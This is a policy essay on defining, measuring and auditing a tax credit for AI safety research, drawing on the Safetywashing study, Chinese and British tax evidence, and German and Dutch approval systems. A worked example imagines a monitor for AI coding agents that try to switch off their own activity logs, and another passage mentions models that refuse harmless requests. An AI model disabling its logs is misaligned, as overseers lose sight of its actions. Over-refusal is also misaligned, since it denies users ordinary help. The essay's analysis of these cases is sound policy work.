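A list of topics also excludes work that its drafters forgot or did not foresee. Neither version of the eight areas names dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A developer would have to argue that these evaluations count as "risk management practices" under governance. Experts' lists also differ. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They include using AI to defend computer networks under systemic safety, reasoning that cyberattacks could take down power grids and lead to conflict between great powers. The proposal's definition of security covers protection against attacks and unauthorized access but doesn't specify whether the protected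 system has to be an AI.

A purpose test would avoid the need for a list. It might cover *research undertaken primarily to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system*. This would separate RLHF projects done mainly for safety from those done for other reasons, if developers described them honestly. But even an honest developer could claim too much. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss researchers who believe they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems, and teams that believe they must build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. A company founded on that belief could sincerely claim the credit for its largest training run. The test might also exclude a company that built a filter against dangerous requests because a bank insisted on it, since the company's primary purpose was to win the contract.

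Under a team test, the credit would cover *research by a unit that the developer has registered as its safety unit and that has no responsibility for products*. Payroll records would make this easy to administer. But a safety unit can do capability research, and its reputation may hide this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. The test would also exclude product engineers who fix a dangerous flaw. When OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, their work would have lost the credit even if it had not changed. Developers would also have a reason to separate safety staff from the people who build the models, which may make the safety staff less useful.

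The remaining approach is to define what does not count. A statute could credit *research on AI systems, except research to improve their general reasoning, coding, planning or accuracy, or to make them faster or cheaper to train or run*. New kinds of safety research would qualify without an amendment, but so would any other research the drafters forgot to exclude, such as work to make a chatbot's personality more appealing. The exclusion for cheaper running costs would also rule out some valuable safety work. A monitor that checks a model's answers for signs of misuse helps little if it is too expensive to run on every conversation. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reducing the cost of safety features as one of the main ways to improve safety, because future developers will then include more of them.

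### Measuring the effect

An effect test would grant the tax credit for research that raises a model's score on an approved safety measure without raising its score on an approved measure of general capability. The test would not depend on the developer's description of its work or its organization chart.

The idea comes largely from Hendrycks and Mazeika. Suppose that model A scores 60 for safety and 50 for general capability. One project turns A into B, which scores 70 for safety and still 50 for capability. Another turns A into C, which scores 75 for safety and 65 for capability. C has the highest safety score, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would consider B the clearer improvement, because a more capable model can also do more harm when it fails or when someone misuses it. They would call C's 15-point gain in capability a capability externality.

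They suggest that researchers improve the balance between the two, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. They do not give a formula, and a literal ratio would be a poor legal test because test scores often have no natural zero. A's ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, while B's is 1.4 and C's is about 1.15. If the testers added 100 points to every capability score, A's ratio would be 0.40 and C's would be about 0.45, so C would improve on A although neither model had changed.

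Their underlying standard does not need a ratio. Safety research, they argue, should make a model safer than it would have become by default. Let ΔS be the change in the safety score, ΔC the change in the capability score, and b the number of safety points that ordinary models gain with each additional point of capability. The gain beyond the default is then

ΔS − b × ΔC

If b is 0.8, the gain is 10 points for B and 15 − 0.8 × 15 = 3 points for C. Adding 100 to every capability score would not affect these results, because they depend only on changes in the scores. A law could require a positive result, which both projects would achieve, or roughly constant capability, which only B would achieve. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report both effects, and treat the stricter standard as an option for the more cautious.

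They apply this to anomaly detection, which means recognizing when an input is unlike the model's training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. But some techniques improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much, so the two can be separated in practice.

### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire with which authors can assess their own papers. It has 15 questions, eight of which are boxes to tick. Half of the boxes concern the research's long-term value:

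- Are the results fragile?
- Is it implausible that a machine could ever do the task much better than people?
- Does the method depend on human reliability?
- Does it trade off strongly against capability or economic value?

The other four concern capability externalities:

- Does the work advance a task that capability researchers usually study?
- Does it help with a general goal, such as reasoning, efficiency, planning or helpfulness?
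- Does skill at the task go with general cognitive ability or education in people?
- Does the work improve safety by advancing other capabilities?

The remaining questions are open-ended. Authors explain which dangers the work reduces and why it improves safety more than capability, and they must name a way it could speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer. No single answer is decisive.

One completed example covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an adversary makes small changes to each image to cause a mistake, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway. According to the form, powerful AI systems might exploit flaws in the goals people set them, and similar training could make those goals harder to exploit. The technique lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive,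 so it has no obvious capability externality. The form lists other researchers' use of adversarial training to improve language models as a possible drawback, but describes the improvement as a one-off gain.

Only two boxes on the form are ticked, for the difficulty of outperforming people and the trade-off against capability. The second tick counts against the research on the questionnaire, because companies may not adopt a technique that makes their products worse, but it supports the case for a subsidy, because a developer is unlikely to pay for such research itself.

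The questionnaire has an obvious weakness as a legal test, because researchers grade their own work. In another example, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess a paper of their own on moral behavior in text-based games. Their team had modified a popular software library so that a language model would produce text faster in the experiments. On the form, they acknowledge that this contributes to capability research, but they leave the box for general goals unticked because other tools already offered similar speed. That judgment is reasonable for a researcher, but a developer's tax department could make it about almost any improvement.

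*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) is a conceptual paper about aligning the values of individuals, organizations, nations and the world. In the questionnaire, Hou and Green answered that the paper reduces catastrophic risk directly by clarifying what any real solution would require, and that it advances capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. An inspector could not test either answer.

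### What *Safetywashing* measured

Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure something other than general capability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model, report a higher safety score and present this as safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same mean and spread, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. These scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the strongest. For each safety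 benchmark, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' safety ranking and their capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100 percent that they were reversed.

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, all scored so that higher is safer.

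| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with deliberately altered wording | 45.8% |
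| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behavior in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. Training computation alone predicted many of the scores nearly as well as capability did. For example, its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 83.1 percent. But more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so a developer could not improve its scores on those measures simply by building a bigger model.

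Two measures of the same safety property can differ greatly in how closely they track capability. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so a calibrated model that is 70 percent sure should be right 70 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways and found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, and another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. A tax authority that used the Brier score to award credits would therefore be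 paying for accuracy.

The authority also could not leave the choice of benchmark to developers. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety measure when the test's designers had included that part only for comparison. That part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, while the part meant to detect bias had a correlation of −37.3 percent.

The study is strong evidence that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, but legislators could not copy its figures directly into a statute. With 26 models, the true correlation for AdvGLUE++ could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 72 percent, and many of the models are related to one another. A legal cutoff at 40 percent would therefore be arbitrary for benchmarks with middling correlations. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks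 as training techniques change, and suggest that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but no longer do.

More importantly, these correlations compare different models, whereas a tax credit would pay for changes to a particular model. A high correlation shows that a developer could raise the safety score by improving capability, not that a given project did so. Testing the same model before and after the research would be a much better way to tell. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would follow a rule requiring such tests, because earlier norms of this kind have eroded, but a tax authority could enforce the rule by refusing the credit to those who didn't.

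### Two projects under an effect test

Suppose the law requires research to raise a model's score on an approved safety measure by at least 5 points and its general capability score by no more than 1 point. The same model must be tested before and after the research. A developer spends $8 million on each of two projects.

One project trains the model to resist jailbreaks. The share of attacks it resists rises from 62 to 81 percent, and its capability score falls from 70 to 69.4. The project qualifies for a 25 percent credit, worth $2 million. A second project trains the model to check its answers against medical reference works. Its truthfulness score rises from 58 to 74, but its capability score also rises, from 70 to 73.5, so the project earns no credit.

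The medical project might prevent more harm, but hospitals would pay for a more accurate model, so the developer has a good reason to do the project without a credit. The result would change if the law paid for gains beyond the default. If ordinary models gain 2 points of truthfulness for each point of capability, the medical project's gain beyond the default is 16 − 2 × 3.5 = 9 points, and it would also earn $2 million.

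Both versions have practical problems. A model that refuses every request mentioning a chemical will resist many attacks, and its score on mathematics problems won't reveal the damage. The law would also need to measure something else, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. If the measured change in capability has a standard error of 1 point, measurement error alone will put a project with no effect on capability over the limit about one time in six.

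A larger problem is that a credit with an effect test pays only for research that succeeds. The general credit also covers research that fails, as long as the company experimented to resolve a real uncertainty. If a safety project has an even chance of reaching the required score, a 25 percent credit has an expected value of 12.5 percent when the developer decides whether to start. The incentive would be weakest for the most uncertain research, which may need a subsidy most.

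### Six hard cases

The table shows how the five draft wordings would apply to six kinds of research. The entries are interpretations, and those in the column for teams are based on the assumption that the developer's safety unit does interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment research, while product and security teams do the rest.

| Research | Topic | Purpose | Measured effect | Team | Exclusions |
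|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | In | In, if the aim is to prevent harm | Out, without an approved score | In | In |
| Adversarial robustness | In | In | In, if capability stays constant | Out | In |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Out, unless listed | In | Out, because testing does not change the model | In | In |
| AI systems used for alignment research | In | In | Out, if capability rises | In | Out for building the system, in for using it |
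| Defensive cybersecurity | In only when it protects AI systems | Out when it protects against human attackers without AI | Usually out | Out | In, except for general coding skill |
| Hallucination reduction | Unclear | Depends on the stated aim | In for calibration, usually out for accuracy | Out | In for calibration, out for accuracy |

The effect test excludes interpretability research and dangerous-capability evaluations, though both are strong candidates for a credit. Interpretability research may take years to improve a safety score, and Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it lacked well-established benchmarks. An evaluation can show that a model is too dangerous to release without changing any score. But evaluations can also advance capabilities, since a realistic set of hacking tasks is useful for training a model to hack. The credit should therefore cover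 the cost of testing on those tasks but not of training on them.

Whether adversarial robustness research is distinct from capability research depends on the kind of attack. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks was not positively correlated with capability, whereas some older tests, which alter the wording of ordinary language tasks, largely measured general language skill. If a tax credit's list of eligible topics just said "robustness", research on both kinds of attack would qualify.

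AI systems that do alignment research are perhaps the hardest case. A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for capability experiments, and the questionnaire lists both research ability and recursive self-improvement among its general goals. A tax credit for developing such a system would directly subsidize capability research. Crediting only the cost of using the system on alignment problems would be safer, but the developer would have to record the purpose of each run.

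Hendrycks and Mazeika rate the use of AI in cyberdefense as neglected and tractable, but somewhat less important than most of their other areas. Whether this work is easy to classify depends on what the credit funds. A narrow tool that detects intrusions poses little difficulty. A general model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify because it can help attackers as well as defenders, and improving it is hard to distinguish from improving its coding ability.

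Research on reducing hallucinations takes several forms. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to avoid accuracy research because it clearly advances general capabilities. Customers already pay for accuracy, so the case for a credit is stronger for research that trains models to indicate when they lack an answer, or that finds out why they give answers that conflict with information they have.

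The exclusions handle these six cases best, but any research the drafters forgot to exclude would also qualify. Requiring research to fall under a listed topic as well would limit that risk. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would then qualify as alignment research, while training it to write better code would not, even if both used RLHF. The effect test could serve as a check in fields with good measures, rather than as a condition for every claim.

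### When a rough line is good enough

Any such rule would still make mistakes. As Narotzki describes it, the 2025 draft would start with broad categories and refine them later. Arbel's summary of the draft contrasts testing and alignment with "pure capability enhancements". The argument for accepting an imprecise boundary is that most of the money would go to the right research and that delay also does harm. Governments have kept general research credits for decades, even though those also rely on imprecise definitions.

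The argument is weaker for AI because developers spend much more on capability than on safety, at least tens of times more by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's estimate. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety research and 50 times as much, $2 billion, on capability research. If a rule admits 95 percent of the safety research and 5 percent of the capability research, the developer can claim $38 million of safety spending and $100 million of capability spending. Safety research is then about 28 percent of the spending that earns the credit. For that share to reach half, the rule could admit no more than 1.9 percent of the capability research. If capability spending were only ten times safety spending, the same rule would make safety research about two thirds of the credited spending.

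This calculation may be too pessimistic, because much capability spending is clearly not safety research. If 90 percent of it goes to large training runs and other work that the law can clearly exclude, only $200 million is open to dispute. The rule could then wrongly admit 15 percent of the disputed work, or $30 million, and safety research would still account for more than half of the credited spending. An imprecise rule can therefore work if most capability spending is easy to exclude and developers cannot redesign or redescribe it to make it harder to exclude.

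The rule for what counts as safety research has to distinguish between projects that compete with each other. Suppose a team could train a model either to refuse dangerous requests or to give more helpful answers. If both projects earn the same credit, the developer has no new reason to choose the first. A rule could classify 90 percent of spending correctly and still have little effect on such choices, if most of that spending goes to projects that were never alternatives to each other.

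The argument also rests on the assumption that wrongly credited capability research wastes public money but does no other damage. If the subsidy speeds up dangerous capabilities, each mistake does harm beyond the lost tax revenue. And for "refining later" to work, the government must be able to take the credit away from developers who have grown used to it. That would be easier if the law set a date for revising the definition and let an agency narrow it without a new act of Congress.

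### A narrow credit or a broad one

A narrow definition would reduce false claims. Congress could, for example, limit the credit to work on jailbreak resistance and specified tests for dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would need to understand only a few kinds of research, and developers would know in advance what qualified. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that concrete goals and measurements have driven nearly all progress in machine learning, so a clear target might also produce better research.

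The drawback is that researchers would move towards whatever is easiest to certify. Suppose a developer has one free team and two possible projects, each costing $4 million. It values the results of an interpretability project at $5 million and those of a jailbreak project at $4.5 million, so without a credit it chooses interpretability. A 25 percent credit for the jailbreak project alone is worth $1 million, so the developer chooses that project instead. The government pays $1 million without increasing total safety research, and the developer does the project it considers less valuable.

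The developer could be wrong about which project matters more, and a government might have good reasons to favor jailbreak resistance. But if the credit favors it only because it is easy to score, the government is steering research by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every project to address a specific failure directly, since better monitoring tools, cheaper safety features and a stronger safety culture also prevent accidents. Ren and colleagues add that effective safety research should focus on problems that will remain or emerge in future models, and existing benchmarks may not cover those.

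Because so much capability spending falls near the line between safety and capability research, a narrow list of topics seems a better starting point than the American proposal's eight broad areas. But the list should include interpretability and evaluations, and projects should not have to improve a benchmark score to qualify. People would then have to judge more claims, and they would get some wrong. Requiring a score for every claim would make inspection easier, but it would give developers a reason to abandon research that nobody yet knows how to score.

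## Checking claims and preventing relabelling

Developers will be the first to apply whatever definition of safety research the law adopts, and they will know far more about their own projects than any inspector. Relabelling means reporting existing or ineligible work as qualifying safety research without changing the work. A 25 percent credit would pay as much for relabelled work as for new research, and relabelling costs the developer much less.

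### How Chinese companies reached a research threshold

The best evidence on relabelling comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a program called InnoCom, which cut the corporate tax rate to 15 percent for high-tech companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of their sales. The normal rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33 percent before 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. In 2008, the government also replaced a single threshold of 5 percent of sales with three: 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. A large company just below 3 percent could therefore cut the tax on all its profits by spending slightly more on research, or by falsely reporting that it had.

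The researchers used tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. In each size group, companies clustered just above their own threshold and not above the other two. Large foreign-owned companies had enjoyed low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to join the program. After the reform ended those rates, they began to cluster at 3 percent as well. Chen and colleagues estimated what research spending would have been without the program, and concluded that in 2011 the program raised reported research by about 25 percent among large companies in the affected range, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

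Part of this increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounting rules place research within a broader category called administrative expenses, which also includes office salaries and business travel. If a company reports a travel bill as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. Among large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, more than a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that companies had understated their sales instead.

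From a model fitted to these patterns, the researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported. This is a share of all their reported research. The share of the increase must be higher, because most of the genuine research would have happened anyway. The model's median participant raised its real research by 16.4 percent. If a company started at 100, its real research would rise to 116.4, and with 24.2 percent relabelling it would report about 154. Relabelling would then make up roughly two thirds of the reported increase. (This combines a median with an average, so it is only a rough guide.)

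Relabelling made up 4.3 percent of reported research for companies at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for those at the ninetieth. Companies with the poorest opportunities for real research relabelled the most. Some of the drop in administrative expenses may not have been relabelling, since companies could have cut office costs to pay for research, or started counting research they had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues treated a quarter of the drop as genuine, the estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and their other estimates barely changed.

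They also simulated replacing the program with an American-style credit, and compared how much tax revenue each policy would lose relative to the real research it added. Without relabelling, the credit cost 0.15 on this measure, against 2.5 for InnoCom. If 24 percent of the research reported under the credit was relabelled, its cost rose to 4.13. The two policies cost the same when relabelling under the credit was just under 14 percent. Their explanation is that companies had to apply for InnoCom and pass a special audit, whereas a credit open to every company leaves auditors less time to check each one.

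A safety credit limited to frontier developers would have few claimants, so auditors could examine all of them every year. The credit would then have the main advantage of the Chinese program without needing a threshold. But relabelling would be harder to detect. Auditors can easily tell that a travel bill isn't research, but a capability project relabelled as safety work would have real experiments behind it. Congress could require developers to report their capability research too, so that moving money to the safety heading would leave a gap in reported capability spending. But if a company's research budget tripled in a year, a gap of $100 million would be hard to notice.

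### Error and fraud in Britain

The United Kingdom publishes unusually good figures on mistaken and dishonest claims for its general research reliefs. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checks a random sample of claims, so it can estimate how common errors are even among claims that look normal, which audits of suspicious claims cannot show. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reports HMRC's estimates that error and fraud made up 17.6 percent of the cost of the reliefs (£1.34 billion) in 2021–22 and 9.9 percent (£759 million) in 2022–23.

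According to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the rate of fraud and error in the research reliefs was 6.4 percent, or £493 million, in 2023–24. The rate was 11.1 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2 percent in the scheme that large companies use. HMRC's illustrative estimate for each of the next two years is 5.3 percent. Even so, the head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on the accounts in *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*, partly because fraud and error in the reliefs were still material.

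HMRC attributes the fall largely to changes it made in 2023, when it began requiring companies to claim digitally and provide additional information about their research. It also assigned many more staff to check claims. This explanation is plausible, since a company that has to describe its projects may be less likely to invent one. But in April 2023 the government also made the scheme for smaller companies less generous, which reduced the reward for a false claim. The number of claims in that scheme had already fallen from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23, by HMRC's count. The latest estimate also uses some new methods, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

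The 3.2 percent rate is a poor guide to what a safety credit would produce, even though AI developers resemble the large companies in that scheme more than the small ones. HMRC officers check whether a project is research, and most work on a new AI model would pass. Under a safety credit, they would have to judge the purpose of the research. The British figures also combine fraud with honest mistakes, which would probably be common under a new law with a vague definition.

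### Is relabelling irrational?

Arbel says the most serious objection to a subsidy is that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. He replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities. He argues that it would therefore be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially since being found out would damage their reputation.

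This answers a narrower worry than the one the Chinese evidence raises. A developer can profit from relabelling without doing any more capability research, just by describing a project it was already running in slightly different words. Arbel's case for the credit assumes that a research director will notice 25 cents on the dollar when choosing between projects. The developer's tax department will also notice it when deciding how to describe them.

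Take a developer that reclassifies $100 million of existing capability work as safety research. A 25 percent credit with no base pays it $25 million. (If the work already earns a general credit of 7 percent and the law forbids claiming both, the gain is $18 million.) Let p be the chance that the tax authority finds the relabelling and recovers the whole credit, and f the penalty as a share of the credit. The expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

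25 × (1 − p × (1 + f))

The usual US penalty is 20 percent for a careless or substantial understatement of tax and 75 percent for civil fraud. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the developer can expect to gain $22 million from relabelling under the lower penalty and about $20.6 million under the higher one. It would lose money on average only if the chance of detection exceeded 83 percent under the lower penalty, or 57 percent under the higher one.

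These calculations leave out the cost of relabelling. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling cost Chinese companies 9.8 percent of the research spending it saved them. If the same ratio applied here, which is little more than a guess, relabelling $100 million would cost $9.8 million, still well below the credit.

Arbel's point about reputation deserves more weight. With a 10 percent chance of detection and the lower penalty, a developer would break even if exposure also cost it $220 million in lost business. A developer caught inventing safety research might well lose that much. But the public would have to find out, and US law keeps tax audits confidential unless the dispute reaches a court. Most relabelling would also look defensible, and few customers would leave because the IRS rejected a developer's claim that training models to follow instructions is alignment research.

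A developer with a small safety program probably wouldn't relabel as much as $100 million. In the Chinese model, exaggerating a little is easy, but it gets much harder as the amount grows. Haykel's fictional developer Matrix spends $40 million on safety. At the average Chinese rate of relabelling, it would report about $52.8 million and collect an extra $3.2 million in tax credits. To add $100 million to its claim, it would have to relabel 71 percent of what it reported, far more than the heaviest Chinese relabellers did. But a developer with $313 million of genuine safety research could relabel $100 million at the average rate.

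A credit that pays only for spending above the previous year's would make the problem worse in one respect. Matrix could report $140 million in the first year, its actual $40 million in the second, and $140 million again in the third. It would collect $25 million every other year without changing its research. An auditor who looked at one year at a time might miss the pattern, so the law would need to let auditors compare several years and require developers to classify similar projects the same way each year.

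### Filing first and facing an audit later

The United States lets a company decide for itself whether its research qualifies. The company works out its credit on Form 6765 and files the form with its tax return. It doesn't have to send in project records, and the IRS usually doesn't ask for them. The IRS generally has three years after the return to open an examination and assess more tax. A company that claims the credit later, through an amended return, must also identify the business components, describe the research on each, and give total wages, supplies and contract costs with the claim.

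Although the company doesn't file its records, it has to keep them in enough detail to show that its costs qualify. The regulation doesn't require timesheets, and many companies instead ask managers afterwards to estimate how their staff spent the year. This is less work than keeping timesheets, but it can cause trouble if the IRS disagrees with the estimates.

The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal Company v. Commissioner* claimed the credit for wages and other costs of designing and building new vessels. To meet the 80 percent rule on experimentation, it relied on estimates and general testimony from its staff. The Tax Court rejected the claim, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges accepted that designing a ship can involve experimentation, but the company had not given them a principled way to work out how much of its employees' time went into it.

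An AI developer would face the same problem with a safety credit. Its engineers may spend a morning on a filter against dangerous requests and an afternoon on response speed, and neither their payslips nor their job titles show the difference. Three years later, some of those engineers will have left, and the developer may have deleted the experimental versions of the model, so an inspector could no longer test what the research changed.

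Self-assessment lets a developer start a project as soon as it has the idea, and the government doesn't have to employ experts to read proposals for work that may never happen. These advantages are largest when claims are numerous and small, but a credit for frontier developers would produce a few large claims.

### Approval by a technical body

In Germany, separate offices judge the research and check the costs. A company that wants the research allowance first describes its project to a certification office, the Bescheinigungsstelle Forschungszulage. The office's specialists decide whether the work is new, uncertain and systematic enough to count as research. If they approve it, the company takes the certificate to its tax office, which has to accept their technical judgment. The tax office checks the wages and other costs, calculates the allowance, and pays out any part that exceeds the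 company's tax bill.

The company can apply before, during or after the project, so it doesn't have to delay its research, but it bears the risk of a refusal if it starts before a decision. Germany also limits the cost to its budget by capping eligible spending at €12 million a year from 2026. At the standard rate of 25 percent, a company can receive at most €3 million a year. A similar cap would make large-scale relabelling pointless, but it would also leave a big AI developer with no incentive to do more research once it reached the limit.

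The Dutch scheme, the WBSO, is stricter about timing. A company has to apply to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency before the work begins. If the agency approves the project, it grants a number of research hours, and the company pays less payroll tax. Staff record their hours by project and by day while the work is under way. After the year ends, the company reports how many hours it actually used, and the agency can visit to inspect the records. These timekeeping rules address the weakness that defeated the American shipbuilder's claim, because an engineer's record from the same week is better evidence than a manager's estimate from three years later.

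Approval takes time and effort, and Britain is testing a lighter version for small and medium-sized companies. In May 2026 HMRC began a pilot that lets these companies ask about up to two difficult points in a claim, including whether a project counts as research. HMRC aims to answer within 40 days of receiving full information, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026). The service is free and voluntary and will run for 12 months, according to the accountancy body ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. Forty days is tolerable for a year-long project, but an AI team may finish an experiment and drop the idea sooner.

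China's program was more demanding because, besides meeting the research threshold, companies needed a minimum share of graduates on their staff and of high-tech products in their sales. Chen and colleagues estimate that certification cost the average participant 4.4 percent of its expected profit. They also estimate that between half and two thirds of the large companies within reach of the threshold did not take part, which suggests that such requirements keep out honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

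Pre-approval is also limited because the specialists judge a proposal, and research rarely follows the proposal. A project to detect deception in a model's reasoning might turn, after two months, into a way of making that reasoning more accurate, but the certificate would still describe the original project. A safety credit would therefore need a second, shorter check when the project ends. The developer would report what had changed, and the technical body could withdraw approval for the part that no longer qualified.

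### One claim from description to payment

This example uses invented figures and assumes that a safety credit pays 25 percent, with no base, on the same kinds of cost as the general credit. A developer wants to build a monitor that watches its AI coding agents and raises an alarm when one tries to switch off its own activity logs. The project costs $9 million: $4 million for staff, $4 million for computing and $1 million for outside testers.

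Under a German-style system, the claim begins with a description of the project. "Improving agent reliability" would be too vague, because it could cover almost anything the company does. A useful description would identify the failure (an agent disabling its logs), the uncertainty (whether a monitor can catch this without constant false alarms), and the experiments that could settle it. It would also state the capability gains the developer expects. A monitor that recognizes bad behavior can also serve as a training signal, which may produce agents that customers prefer for ordinary coding. The technical body could approve the monitor but exclude the later agent training. Under the American system, the developer would write much the same description for its own files and might never show it to anyone.

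Staff time is the simplest cost to check. Eight engineers who each earn $400,000 spend nearly all their time on the monitor, so all $3.2 million of their wages count. Four others divide their time equally between the monitor and a commercial product, so half their wages count, which adds $800,000. The auditor can compare the engineers' time records with the dates when they changed the monitor's code. These won't match exactly, since engineers also read, think and attend meetings. But if someone charged half a year to the project and never touched its code or documents, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

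Computing is harder to check, because the software that assigns work to a developer's chips normally records who started a job, how many chips it used and for how long, but not what the job was for. An engineer could run a capability experiment from the safety team's account, and the log would look the same. A better system would attach an approved project number to each job when it starts, and keep the settings and results. The auditor could then pick 30 jobs at random and ask the engineers to explain them. Large jobs should be more likely to be picked, because a handful of them may account for most of the money.

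Who owns the computers would also affect the claim. In this example, the developer uses 2 million chip-hours at $2 each. It runs 800,000 of them on its own chips, and that $1.6 million doesn't count under the general credit's rules. The other 1.2 million, which cost $2.4 million, are on rented chips and may count, although a developer with exclusive use of a data center could fail the Treasury's test. The test is meant to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion piece, argues that the test shouldn't exclude capacity that a company reserves in a provider's data center, because renting capacity isn't the same as owning it.

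The outside testers' fee counts at 65 percent, or $650,000. The whole claim then looks like this:

| Cost | Amount spent | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $4 million | $4 million |
| Rented computing | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Computing on the developer's own chips | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Outside testers | $1 million | $0.65 million |
| Total | $9 million | $7.05 million |

The credit is worth about $1.76 million, or just under 20 percent of the project's cost. If the rented computing failed the Treasury's test, the credit would fall to about $1.16 million, or 13 percent.

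Developers would be more tempted to relabel the cost of shared infrastructure. The monitor is a modified version of the developer's main model, which cost, say, $500 million to train. The developer could argue that the monitor could not exist without that model, and assign 1 percent of the training cost to the project. That would add $5 million to the claim, more than the developer paid the project's staff. Auditors would struggle to show that 1 percent was wrong, because no correct percentage exists. The law should exclude the cost of training a general model and count only the additional computing that the safety project needs. The same rule could cover data centers, security and management, perhaps with a small fixed allowance for overheads.

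The auditor may also need access to the monitor and to the agents it watches. Even if the credit doesn't depend on how well the monitor works, somebody has to confirm that it exists and does roughly what the developer described. The auditor could check this in an hour on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the system away. Developers will reasonably worry about trade secrets, because the logs show how many chips a company uses and which ideas it is trying. A reviewer who later joined a competitor could do a lot of damage. Limits on what reviewers may copy, and a period before they can work for another developer, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

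After these checks, the tax authority would pay the credit or deduct it from the tax bill. In the American system, the developer receives its $1.76 million first, and the authority asks about the 30 jobs a few years later, if at all.

### Who could judge a claim

The tax authority has to play some part, since only it can recover money through the tax system. It can demand records, impose penalties and keep what it learns confidential, but it lacks knowledge of AI. The summary of Arbel's 2025 draft suggests that the IRS draw on its experience of evaluating research claims, require detailed safety documentation, and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. The documentation would help. The benchmarks are less reliable, because Ren and colleagues found that many of them track general capability. The IRS also has engineers who assist with research credit examinations, but judging whether a training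 run was meant to make a model safer is different from judging the design of a ship.

A tax authority needs more than a large staff to check these claims. HMRC had 66,416 full-time equivalent staff in March 2026, yet research reliefs still contributed to its qualified audit opinion. It would need only a few people for a safety credit, but they would have to be able to read a machine learning experiment and find the weak point in the developer's account of it.

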